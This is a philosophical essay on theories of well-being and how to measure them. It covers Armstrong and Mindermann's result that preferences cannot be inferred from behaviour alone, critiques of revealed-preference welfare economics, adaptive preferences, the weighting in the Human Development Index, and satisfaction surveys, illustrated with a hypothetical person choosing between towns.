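Even if desire theorists agreed about which desires count, they would still have to find out what a person desires. Some AI researchers hope to build systems that infer people's goals from their behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that observation alone cannot identify those goals if people are not fully rational.

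Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a value to each action, for that person, in each situation. The planner is the rule that turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They then suppose that an observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. If π is that complete pattern of behaviour, a planner and a reward function fit it when p(R) = π.

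Their first result is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof is short, because one can always define a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. In Mira's case, at least three descriptions fit her move to B:

| What Mira wants | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To live in B | She picks what she wants most | Moves to B |
| To avoid B | She picks what she wants least | Moves to B |
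| Nothing in particular | She moves to B whatever she wants | Moves to B |

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, argue that this principle does not help.

If a planner and reward function fit a person's behaviour, a short program can recover the behaviour from them by applying the planner to the reward function. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. But another short program can turn the behaviour into an absurd pair, such as one describing a person who wants nothing and acts that way regardless, or a person who values each action simply because she takes it. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

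The opposite of the right answer is also about as simple as the right answer. Let −R be the reward function with every value reversed, and let −p be a planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives and then applies p. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So if Mira's behaviour is consistent with her wanting B and making a few ordinary mistakes in pursuing it, it is equally consistent with her wanting the reverse and being very bad at getting it. The second description is only a few symbols longer than the first.

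These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are easy to write. Someone could invent a language that gives the right answer a one-character name, but only if they already knew the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but have not proved, that a sensible account of a person would be much more complicated than the absurd ones. Such an account would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An economist would need to know how much to subtract in each case to recover the buyers' real preferences.

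Nobody seriously believes that Mira always picks the town she least wants to live in. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. The theorem therefore shows that step 2 of the argument needs support from something besides choices. It doesn't show that Mira's desires are unknowable, and a desire theorist can accept it without giving up the theory.

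Choosing between the sensible descriptions is harder than finding an assumption that excludes the absurd ones. Perhaps Mira would pay 1,100 for a flat in B because she likes B that much, or perhaps because the letting agent first showed her a flat at 1,500, which made 1,100 look cheap. If a researcher showed her the flats in another order, she might refuse to pay more than 1,000. To decide which figure reflects what she wants, the researcher would still need a view about which order misled her. Asking Mira might not settle it either, since people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

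### Whether the missing assumptions concern what is good

Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, draws the stronger conclusion that economists cannot infer welfare from choices without taking a view on what people should value, because behaviour leaves welfare undetermined along five dimensions. Economists who use this method often present it as neutral on that question.

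Mira's move can illustrate each dimension. The "partitioning of the alternative space" is the division of possibilities into options, and an analyst must decide whether B in summer and B in winter are one option or two. The "preference domain" is what her preferences are about, which could include her mother's health as well as her own life. The "choice rule" connects her preferences to her choices, and Mira may have taken the first acceptable flat instead of looking for the best one. The "social technology" presumably covers how other people and institutions affect what her choices lead to. If landlords in A had turned her away, her lease in B would be weak evidence that she preferred B. The "phenomenological mapping" relates her preferences to her experience, so the analyst needs a view about how getting what she wants will feel to her and whether that matters.

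Kolmar adds a sixth difficulty, which is that people often choose between options they have never experienced. Mira has lived in all three towns, but most people who move have not lived in every place they are considering.

Kolmar thinks analysts cannot settle these matters without making claims about what people ought to care about, so any version of the method definite enough to rank someone's options will contain some of these claims. He concludes that economists who use the method rely in practice on an objective theory of well-being, even though they think they are deferring to people's own attitudes.

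Analysts probably do need some assumptions beyond the choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion by a different route. But those assumptions may not all have to be about what is good for people whatever they want. If an analyst assumes that the letting agent's first flat influenced Mira, the assumption is about her psychology. If the analyst ignores her promise to her mother because only genuine desires count, that is a claim about well-being, but Mira's own attractions still determine which town is best for her. The analyst clearly takes an objectivist position only if they ignore one of Mira's desires because its object isn't worth wanting. To establish his full conclusion, Kolmar has to show that analysts cannot avoid such judgements.

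Even the weaker conclusion matters for conflicts between measures. If a defender of B has to decide which of Mira's choices were mistakes and which of her desires count, she is making judgements that a defender of C could dispute. She then can't say that her evidence from rents is plain fact while the indicator score for C depends on somebody's opinion about what makes a life good.

### Inconsistent choices and Fumagalli's reply

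These judgements are hardest to avoid when a person's choices conflict. Suppose Mira chooses B if the agent shows her A first, but chooses A if it shows her B first. Many economists would say that one of these choices is an error and would try to work out what she would have chosen without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this approach preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they object that it treats people as if each had a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences inside them, and that psychologists have no general reason to believe in such an agent. Adam Oliver, who works on social policy, objects that a planner cannot tell which of two inconsistent choices is the error, and that the person who made them may not regard either as an error.

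In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that economists must state the values they use to decide what counts as welfare when a person's choices are inconsistent. They formalise several of these values and compare the approaches based on them. They think the most desirable value is probably normative individualism, roughly the idea that the standard for a person's welfare should come from that person. They also show that an economist who defines welfare in advance may violate it. For example, if an economist decides before meeting Mira that her calmest or healthiest choice shows what is good for her, she might reject that standard. To deal with errors without abandoning individualism, they propose a further value, consumer autonomy, based on their own account of what an error is.

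Another response is to stop looking for consistent preferences. Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, would judge policies by the opportunities they give people, whatever people do with them. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, objects that this approach can compare two sets of opportunities only when one set contains everything in the other. The approach also wouldn't show which town is best for Mira, because she already has the opportunity to live in any of the three.

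In his 2025 paper, Fumagalli defends the attempt to reconstruct informed preferences. In response to the first objection, he argues that economists don't have to believe in an inner rational agent. They can require that a preference be consistent and rest on accurate information without saying anything about the psychological process that produced it.

He illustrates this with the economist Douglas Bernheim, who treats one option as clearly better than another for a person if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice between them changes with the circumstances, Bernheim leaves the comparison open unless he can show that one of the choices was a mistake. He counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicted with information they had, and would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding.

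This method can give useful answers even when choices vary. Suppose Mira would pay between 350 and 450 more to live in B than in A, and between 150 and 250 more to live in C than in A, depending on the order in which she sees the flats. She then ranks B first whatever the order. But if the range for B ran from 200 to 450, it would overlap with the range for C, and we could not tell from these figures alone which she prefers. Bernheim admits that his method may not settle much when a person's choices are inconsistent in many ways.

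Fumagalli thinks such cases are rare. Economists can often reconstruct preferences from the consistent part of a person's choices, and people in experiments have been willing to revise intransitive choices (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A) once they notice them. He also points out that economists can use eye-tracking to check whether someone looked at all the options, and factual questions to check whether they understood them.

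This is a good answer to the claim that inconsistent choices make reconstruction hopeless. Oliver may be right that a planner often cannot identify the error. But an economist who knows that Mira misread the rent in a listing can justify disregarding that choice without relying on any theory of the good life. When no such justification is available, the economist can report a range.

Fumagalli's conditions do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, though. Someone who always chose what she wanted least could be fully informed, and her choices could be consistent, because reversing a consistent ranking produces another consistent ranking. To exclude this possibility, an economist has to assume that people's choices generally serve their goals, which is reasonable but does not follow from the choices being consistent.

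Fumagalli also concedes part of Kolmar's case. He accepts that reconstructing someone's preferences usually involves assumptions about what welfare is, but he attributes this to the concept of welfare rather than to a fault in his theory, since calling a person well off partly describes them and partly evaluates how they are doing. If he is right, the need for these assumptions doesn't put informed-preference theories at a disadvantage to their rivals, though it does mean they are no more neutral.

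He also argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people better off than satisfying confused ones. His evidence includes cases where poor information kept people from reaching their goals and cases where someone with intransitive preferences was exposed to a sure loss. A hedonist can agree that people who know what they are choosing are less likely to waste money, but still deny that reaching their goals is what makes their lives go well.

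Mira is informed, and her preference for B may be as consistent as Fumagalli requires. He acknowledges that in some cases philosophers dispute whether satisfying an informed preference is good for a person, but replies that many other cases are not in dispute. Mira's case is one of the disputed ones, because she knows that she would feel better in A.

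## The objective-list case for indicators

An objective-list theorist can accept what Mira's diary and her rents show and still conclude that Town C is best for her, because she is healthier there, better trained and closer to her friends. The argument for measuring well-being with indicators goes like this:

1. Certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.
2. Other people can observe, at least roughly, how much of each thing a person has.
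3. So to find out how well someone's life is going, we should check how much of each she has.

Step 2 is more plausible for some goods than for others. A clinic can record Mira's blood pressure, but no office records whether she is a good parent or appreciates beauty, both of which are on Parfit's list. Step 3 gives a single ranking only if the analyst can combine the separate scores.

### Contentment in bad circumstances

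Much of the case for indicators rests on people whose lives seem bad by almost any standard but who don't say so. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) describes how people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may not know that things could be different. They learn to enjoy small mercies and to want only what they can get, which is sensible because it spares them disappointment. Wants and contentment shaped in this way are called adaptive preferences. They make deprivation look milder in happiness surveys and in measures of how far people get what they want. Sen insists that an underfed or overworked person is deeply deprived whatever those measures show.

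Some anthropologists had noticed that a woman in rural India might find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or answer by describing how her family was doing. They doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied to her. Sen replies that an unequal division of food and medical care lasts longer when those who get less do not think of themselves as having separate interests. Illness and hunger are also bad for a woman who has formed no view about her welfare.

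He therefore recommends looking at how long people live and at their nutrition, health and education, especially in poor countries. His own example is the ratio of women to men, which does not depend on what women say about their lives. In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only about 93 in India. If India had matched the African average of 102, it would have had about 30 million more women.

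The best-known evidence for adaptation comes from a health survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine struck. Lal and Seal (1949) published it as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen drew attention to the answers of widows and widowers, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum repeats his figures in a passage reproduced in course notes from Pomona College. Among the widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tended to have especially poor health and nutrition.

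If the widows were in worse health than the widowers, their answers were badly misleading. But the evidence Nussbaum presents for their worse health is a generalisation about Indian widows, and she does not compare each woman's answer with a medical examination. The gap might also have other causes. According to the notes, one student suggested that the women may have had other priorities. Some may have been unwilling to complain to an official, in which case their answers would be inaccurate but would not show that they were content. More recent data support the general claim that widows are worse off, though not the claim about health. In *Widowhood, gender and disadvantage in India*, James, Sadhu and Bloom (2025) find that among Indians aged 45 and over, a higher percentage of widows than of widowers do not work.

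The survey is also weaker evidence against hedonism than it first appears. It asked about health, and a hedonist could use a doctor's records to learn about that. Someone in poor health who truly feels fine would be a harder case for hedonism, which implies that her illness is bad for her only if it causes her pain or deprives her of pleasure at some point.

### Wants that shrink and wants that grow

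In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes meeting women in the desert near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered together that they were cleaner now.

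Their discontent had risen sharply, so a survey of contentment before and after the programme might have suggested that it did harm. A list that included hygiene would have recorded an improvement. Choice data could mislead in the same way. In *Miswanting*, Sunstein (2026) thinks willingness to pay is generally a reasonable measure of value, but worries that people who have become used to dirty air may offer little for cleaner air.

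A desire theorist can reply that the women lacked information and would have wanted clean water if they had known its benefits. This seems right about the village, so the case is a stronger objection to relying on people's actual desires than to relying on their informed ones. The reply works less well for Jayamma, a labourer Nussbaum also met, who knew that women at her brick kiln earned less than men for heavier work. She did not protest or seem to think that the kiln was wronging her. But she may have wanted higher pay and seen no point in asking for it, so we can infer little about her desires from her silence.

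The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to correct wants like these without relying on a list. He counted a desire as rational only if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor and still eats stale bread to save money. Brandt thought this exaggerated desire to save would fade once the man understood where it came from. Nussbaum objects that nobody can call the desire exaggerated without a view about how much people should care about money. Brandt could answer that the test is only whether the desire fades, but then he would have to accept the man's frugality as rational if it survived.

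Nussbaum gives people's desires a limited role in justifying her list, and she thinks it matters that the village women like the changes and would not choose to go back. She also doesn't think that all adaptation is bad. A child who wants to fly like a bird and later gives up the idea is probably better off for it. So the analyst has to separate adjustments that distort a person's wants from harmless ones, and critics ask whether anyone can do that without already having a list.

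Nussbaum's list is meant to guide political principles. It names capabilities, the things people are able to do or be, so that people remain free to decide which to pursue. Most indicators record what people have achieved. For example, a low body weight doesn't show whether a woman is fasting for religious reasons or cannot afford food. To apply the list as she intends, an analyst would also need evidence about the options people had.

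People's standards can also rise. Berggren (2026), in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, models people who invest in broadening their outlook and refining their tastes. In the model, this investment is good in itself, but it also raises the standard by which people judge their lives. A good school could therefore improve its pupils' lives and lower the satisfaction they later report.

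Suppose people report the difference between what they have and what they expect. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a pupil has 6 and expects 5 before going to a better school, so she reports +1. Afterwards she has 7 and expects 7, so she reports 0. If the wider outlook she gained there is worth more than one point in itself, her life has improved even though her report has fallen.

The model shows that this could happen, but not that any real school has had this effect. It also assumes that developing one's outlook is good apart from the satisfaction it brings, which a hedonist would deny. Berggren recommends adding indicators of meaning and personal growth to satisfaction surveys, along with measures of how people's expectations are changing. This is reasonable for anyone who accepts that assumption.

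### From a list to a score

The most widely used score of this kind is the Human Development Index, which the economist Mahbub ul Haq launched at the UN Development Programme in 1990 with Sen's help. It combines health, education and income. The analyst first rescales each one so that a fixed minimum becomes 0 and a fixed maximum becomes 1:

Health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)

Education = ½ × (expected years of schooling / 18 + mean years of schooling / 15)

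Income = (ln y − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

Expected years of schooling are the years a child starting school now can expect to complete, and mean years are those that adults aged 25 and over have completed. Income per person, y, is in international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices. The logarithm makes an extra thousand dollars count for less in a rich country than in a poor one. The index is the geometric mean of the three results:

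HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

The UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025* lists India's 2023 figures as a life expectancy of 72.0 years, 13.0 expected years of schooling, 6.9 mean years of schooling, and an income of 9,047 dollars per person.

| Component | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health | (72.0 − 20) / 65 | 0.800 |
| Education | ½ × (13.0 / 18 + 6.9 / 15) | 0.591 |
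| Income | ln(9,047 / 100) / ln(75,000 / 100) | 0.681 |
| HDI | (0.800 × 0.591 × 0.681)^(1/3) | 0.685 |

Before 2010 the index used an ordinary average, which lets a high score on one component fully offset a low score on another. The geometric mean it has used since penalises uneven results. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index starts from households, whereas the Human Development Index describes whole countries. It uses a counting method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed. The index has ten indicators, each with a cut-off below which a household counts as deprived. Health, education and living standards each carry a third of the weight, divided equally among their indicators. People count as poor if their household's deprivations add up to at least a third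 of the total weight.

For example, nutrition and school attendance each have a weight of 1/6, so a household deprived in both reaches 1/3 and its members count as poor. Electricity, drinking water and sanitation each have a weight of 1/18, so a household that lacks only these three reaches 1/6 and its members do not count as poor. The index multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average sum of their deprivation weights. If 20% of people are poor and that average is 0.5, the index is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Exceeding the cut-off on one indicator never offsets a deprivation in another, so a household cannot make up for a malnourished child by owning a better stove.

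### What the weights imply

A list theory says which things are good for people, but it rarely says how much of one is worth how much of another. Suppose Mira's indicator scores, which the researcher averaged with equal weights, break down like this:

| Option | Health | Training | Friendships | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Town B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
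| Town C | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Town C is highest on all three, so it comes first whatever the weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights. If friendships count double, A scores 0.60 and B about 0.58, so A moves ahead.

Even C's lead depends on what the researcher left off the list. Many list theorists count enjoyment as a good, and Mira enjoys A most. If the researcher adds enjoyment as a fourth item, scored by dividing Mira's diary averages by ten, A scores 0.70 on it and C scores 0.55. With the remaining weight shared equally among the other three items, A overtakes C once enjoyment carries more than about 57% of the weight. A theorist who thinks both health and enjoyment matter still has to decide whether that is too much weight for enjoyment.

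The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that a theory could settle such questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a theory of well-being would have to explain how its different goods compare, and that such a theory is unlikely because the comparisons depend so much on context. But according to the encyclopedia, a view like Scanlon's, which counts success in one's aims and good personal relations among the things that make a life go well, could perhaps be developed to help people choose between them. Someone deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from her friends weighs these goods, but that doesn't show that the same weights would suit anyone else.

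Giving every component equal weight may look neutral, but it still commits the analyst to particular exchange rates. In the Human Development Index, the extra income per person that adds as much to the score as one more year of life expectancy is

y × ln(y / 100) / (L − 20)

where L is life expectancy. This holds for small changes, and the 2025 report's figures give these results:

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Income equivalent of one year | Share of income |
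|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 688 | 57.6 | 35 | 5% |
| India | 9,047 | 72.0 | 780 | 9% |
| Iceland | 69,117 | 82.7 | 7,200 | 10% |

The economist Martin Ravallion (2012) criticised these exchange rates in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. He found that the switch to a geometric mean had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. A poor country's index could rise even if its health system collapsed, as long as its economy grew a little. On the figures above, South Sudan's score would go up slightly if it lost a year of life expectancy while its income per person rose by 40 dollars.

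A defender of the index could answer that 35 dollars buys far more for someone in South Sudan than for someone in Iceland. That is true but only partly answers the criticism, because a year of life is also worth a smaller share of income in South Sudan. The dollar value of a year of life also depends on the minimum the UN chose for life expectancy. If that minimum were 40 instead of 20, a year of life in India would be worth about 1,270 dollars instead of 780, even though nobody's health or income had changed.

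Ravallion also thought the index gave schooling an unreasonably high value, many times what schooling adds to earnings. In India, one more year of mean schooling raises the index as much as about 2,300 dollars per person, a quarter of average income. A list theorist has a better answer to this objection, because if knowledge is good in itself, a year of school should be worth more than the income it brings. But that doesn't explain why the year should be worth 2,300 dollars rather than 1,000 or 5,000.

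Ravallion wanted the index's trade-offs to be more explicit. People could then see which trade-offs they were being asked to accept, though they could still disagree about whether to accept them.

### Taking the weights from preferences

One response is to let the people whose lives are being scored decide what matters more. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They compiled 136 aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists, then asked about 4,600 people in the United States to choose between two options that would give them more of some aspects and less of others. For example, they might choose between slightly better health and much more time with friends. In other questions, they chose between policies affecting everyone in the country.

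From many such choices, the economists estimated how much a small improvement in each aspect adds to the appeal of an option. They propose using these estimates as weights in an index. The change in a person's well-being is then roughly

w₁ × (change in aspect 1) + w₂ × (change in aspect 2) + …

where people rate their own level of each aspect in a survey and the w's are the estimated weights.

Happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the largest weights, but several aspects that surveys measure less often had weights at least as large, including the well-being of one's family, financial and physical security, living by one's values, and freedom of choice. These respondents evidently cared about more than feeling happy. A hedonist could reply that they were stating what they want, and that hedonism is not a theory of what people want. The choices were also hypothetical, and some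 aspects overlap. Someone who chooses "more security" may be thinking partly of the peace of mind it would bring, so it is hard to say how much weight security deserves by itself.

Some people may have no settled exchange rates to report. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations, and allowed them to answer "Don't know". About 26% said they could not rank their own situation against some alternative. For these people, the survey yields a range of equivalent incomes instead of a single figure, and the analyst has to turn it into a score:

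score = (1 − α) × lowest + α × highest

where α is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose one person's range runs from 1,200 to 2,000 a month, while another person's equivalent income is exactly 1,500. At α = 0 the first person is worse off, and at α = 1 the second is. In the Dutch data, only 42% of the people in the bottom tenth at α = 0 were still there at α = 1. Burone and Decancq argue that respect for preferences does not determine α, so the analyst has to make a value judgement even when everyone's stated preferences are taken at face value.

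Taking weights from preferences also changes what an indicator list measures. When experts choose both the list and the weights, the score reflects their view of what is good for people instead of people's own preferences. A list theorist should want this if the experts are right. With weights from a survey, the score estimates what people want, but only among the goods someone has listed. A national average could still misrepresent Mira if she cares less about health than most people do.

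Preference-based weights can also bring back the problem that indicators were supposed to solve. Before the government programme, the women near Mahabubnagar might have given clean water very little weight. If so, an index using their weights would have understated their lack of it, as a survey of their contentment might have. The analyst could instead ask only people who have lived both with and without clean water, as Nussbaum's attention to the women's later views suggests. But the analyst would then be overriding everyone else's preferences, and would need to explain why experience makes people better judges of how much clean water matters.

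Using Mira's own weights would not make the indicators match her choices. Town C is ahead of Town B on health, training and friendships, so no positive weights on those three can put B first. Since she knows this and still prefers B, she must care about something the list leaves out, perhaps living near her mother. The researcher could add that to the list because Mira wants it, but the list would then depend on her desires. If he leaves it out because he judges that it isn't good for her, the indicators will still favour C, and Mira can ask him to justify that judgement.

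## Does each theory really select one measure?

Hedonism seems to favour affect reports, desire-satisfaction theory choice data, and objective-list theory indicators. But each pairing also assumes that the measure is the best evidence of what the theory counts as good for people, and a different measure could be better evidence. If people described their feelings badly but were good at choosing what feels best, a hedonist might learn more from their choices than from their reports.

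In *Well-Being Coherentism*, the philosopher Gil Hersch separates what well-being is from how to measure it. He claims that in principle any measure of well-being can represent any theory of it. People who share a theory may prefer different measures. Someone who thinks well-being consists in mental states could follow the psychologist Ed Diener, who asks people to evaluate their lives, or Kahneman, who adds up reports of momentary feeling. People can also agree on a measure but disagree about what it measures.

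Hersch's claim is weaker than it may sound. Using Mira's rents as a sign of her pleasure involves no contradiction, but neither does using her shoe size. Her rents are a better sign because they probably have something to do with how pleasant she finds each town. So a theory cannot choose a measure by itself, but some measures will still be much better than others for someone who holds it.

### Satisfaction surveys as evidence of preferences

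Hersch bases his claim on two defences of surveys that ask people how happy or satisfied they are. The obvious defence is that well-being is a state of mind and people can report it. The philosopher Erik Angner and the legal scholar Matthew Adler reject that theory of well-being. They consider whether someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfying preferences could use the surveys anyway.

According to Hersch, Angner answers that the surveys may be imperfect, indirect measures of preference satisfaction. People who get more of what they want often feel more satisfied, so their answers are some evidence of how far their preferences are satisfied. Angner's earlier paper, *Subjective well-being* (2010), offers a reading closer to hedonism. It interprets such measures as presupposing "preference hedonism", the view that well-being consists in having the mental states one desires.

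Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, calls his version the preference-realisation defence. Each person ranks possible lives, and their ranking may depend on health, freedom and friendships as well as feelings. Their reported satisfaction is a fallible sign of how high their actual life comes in that ranking. Hypochondriacs and deceived spouses will misjudge their lives, but most people know roughly how healthy they are and how their friendships are going.

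Adler takes this defence seriously but rejects it. One problem is that people want different things and use the scale differently. Suppose Phyllis earns 3,000 a month and has back pain, Gina earns 2,600 and has none, and both rate their satisfaction at 7. (The two women come from Adler, but the figures are invented.) If they have the same preferences and use the scale the same way, getting rid of the pain must be worth 400 a month to each of them. If they have the same preferences but Gina's 7 means what Phyllis would call a 6, it is worth less than 400. If they have different preferences, their answers don't show what either would pay to be rid of the pain. Adler points out that if one person rates chocolate ice cream at 7 and another rates vanilla at 7, we still don't know which flavour either prefers.

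Asking the same person twice doesn't necessarily help, because their preferences or their use of the scale may have changed. Adler cites a study in which Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to rate their health from 0 to 100. One group was told that 100 meant perfect health and another that it meant perfect health for someone their age, and the two groups gave very similar average ratings. A third group, told that 100 meant the perfect health of a 20-year-old, gave lower ratings on average. People in the first group had apparently compared themselves with others their age. Someone who does this could give the same answer at 50 and at 80 even though their health had got much worse.

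People also misjudge their own lives when they answer. Adler cites research from a review by Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, in which how often people went on dates correlated strongly with their life satisfaction only if the interviewer had asked about dating first. Finding a dime on a copying machine made people report more satisfaction with their whole lives. A desire theorist would disregard that increase unless finding the dime had satisfied a major desire.

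Averages can mislead even if nobody makes such mistakes. Adler imagines four situations that are worth 20, 15, 10 and 0 to both Phyllis and Gina. In 2010 one woman is in the best situation and the other is in the worst, so the average is 10. In 2011 they are in the two middle situations, and the average is 12.5. But if both women express the same ranking on a survey with the numbers 7, 5, 4 and 3, their average answer falls from 5 to 4.5. A government that averaged the answers would think the women's lives had got worse overall.

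Adler therefore prefers stated-preference surveys, which ask people to rank several options. The interviewer can ask Mira whether she would rather live in A at one rent or B at another, so she doesn't have to turn her preference into a number on a satisfaction scale. If her preferences differ from her neighbour's, or change next year, her rankings will differ or change too. These surveys also usually give people information about the options, which matters if only informed preferences count.

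Stated-preference surveys have well-known faults. Respondents may overstate what they would pay, and the amount they offer for a safer product may barely rise when the reduction in risk doubles. Adler replies that anyone who uses satisfaction surveys to study preferences also has to assume that people have reasonably coherent preferences and answer sincerely. This is a good reply to a defender of satisfaction surveys, but not to someone who would rather look at what people buy.

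His claim that stated-preference surveys are no worse in any respect may also be too strong. In these surveys people rank lives they have not lived, whereas in a satisfaction survey they rate only the life they know. Healthy people rate life with a disease lower than patients do. Adler thinks this may come partly from different rating scales or preferences, but it may also come from healthy people's ignorance of what the disease is like. To the extent that it does, a desire theorist has some reason to consult the patients' satisfaction as well as the healthy people's rankings.

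### Nine pairings of theory and measure

A desire theorist who relies on a survey of feelings assumes that feelings go along with getting what one wants. With a similar factual assumption, someone who holds any of the three theories could rely on any of the three measures. Each cell of this table gives the assumption under which someone who holds the theory should trust the measure.

| Theory | Affect reports | Choice data | Indicator list |
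|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | People notice their feelings and describe them accurately | People predict their feelings well and choose what they expect to feel best | The listed conditions reliably bring pleasure or prevent pain |
| Desire-satisfaction theory | People feel better the more they get what they want | People understand their options and choose what they genuinely want | People want the listed things about as much as the weights imply |
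| Objective-list theory | People feel better the more of the listed goods they have | People recognise the listed goods and choose the options that provide them | The records show how much of each good people really have |

Much of the middle column reduces to whether people have true beliefs about their options, judge well what is good for them and choose with their own good in mind. As *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* explains, the philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts choices as evidence of well-being under these conditions, whichever theory of well-being is correct.

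The assumption in the bottom right cell is enough for a list theorist to trust the separate scores, but not their total, which also depends on how the scores are weighted.

Researchers can test some of the assumptions in the table. Adler describes a study in which Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people who had a colostomy, a surgical opening that diverts waste into a bag, with former patients whose bowels worked normally again. The current patients reported slightly lower life satisfaction and slightly better moods than the former patients, but neither difference was statistically significant. Yet on average the current patients said they would give up 16% of their life span to return to perfect health, which would be almost five years for someone with 30 years left.

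If the patients' moods had matched how far they were getting what they wanted, they should not have been willing to give up so many years of life. Adler takes their willingness as substantial evidence that they cared about having a healthy bowel for its own sake. A desire theorist who used their moods to decide whether to fund a treatment would therefore undervalue the treatment. A hedonist could look at the same answers and conclude that the trade would be bad for the patients, since they would lose years of life and feel no better.

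Adler admits that the patients may have wrongly expected to feel better after the treatment. Suppose researchers told them that former patients' moods were no better than theirs, and the patients then offered to give up only a few weeks. This would suggest they had mostly wanted to feel better, and a desire theorist could go back to trusting their moods in cases of this kind.

### When a hedonist should use choices

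Suppose affect reports correlate at 0.5 with people's true feelings and choices correlate at 0.7. A hedonist who must use only one of these measures should use choices. If the measures and the feelings follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that a measure puts two randomly selected cases in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is its correlation with true feeling. This gives about 67% for the reports and 75% for the choices.

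Choices could track feelings better than reports do, even though they involve an extra step. A report depends only on how well a person describes a feeling, while a choice depends on how well they predict the feeling and how closely they act on the prediction. If predictions correlate at 0.8 with feelings, choices correlate at 0.9 with predictions, and the errors at each step are independent, choices correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with feelings. Reports would do worse if their correlation with feelings were below 0.72.

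A hedonist who could use both measures would do slightly better still. If the measures' errors are independent, the best weighted combination correlates at about 0.75 with true feeling. Choices get about twice the weight of reports in that combination, once both are on a common scale.

These correlations are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because nobody can directly observe another person's true feelings. Researchers would have to compare both measures with other signs of feeling, such as facial expressions or stress hormones. They would need some idea of what feeling is to choose these signs. This is part of what Hersch describes as a circle between theory and measurement.

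A correlation across many people may also be a poor guide to one of them. Mira knowingly pays more rent to live in a town she enjoys less. A hedonist who knows this should not treat her rent as evidence of her pleasure, even if most people's choices are excellent evidence of theirs.

The measure most closely tied to a theory is not always the most accurate one for it, though people often assume it is. A measure has a constitutive link to well-being if it records what well-being consists in, and an evidential link if it only indicates well-being. If hedonism is true, affect reports have a constitutive link and choices have an evidential one. But a person's report of a feeling can still be wrong. Similarly, a man's answer to "How much do you weigh?" is about his weight and his trouser size is not, but if he always subtracts ten kilos, his trouser size may give a better estimate.

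The other two theories face the same problem. A desire theorist may use people's choices as a measure, but someone can sign a lease without genuinely wanting the flat. A list theorist who values knowledge may count years of schooling, but a child can spend years in school without learning to read.

Still, a constitutive link gives a researcher a reasonable place to start. Without evidence about how accurate the measures are, a hedonist would start by asking people how they feel, because this requires fewer assumptions than inferring their feelings from the rents they pay. Evidence that the answers are inaccurate should reduce the hedonist's confidence in the survey, but not in hedonism.

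### Where life satisfaction fits

The table has no obvious row for the life-satisfaction theory, on which well-being consists in a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Plant (2025) argues in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that adding a row for it would not really add a new theory. To judge how my life is going, I have to compare it with how I want it to go, so the theory amounts to Parfit's version of the desire theory that counts only global desires.

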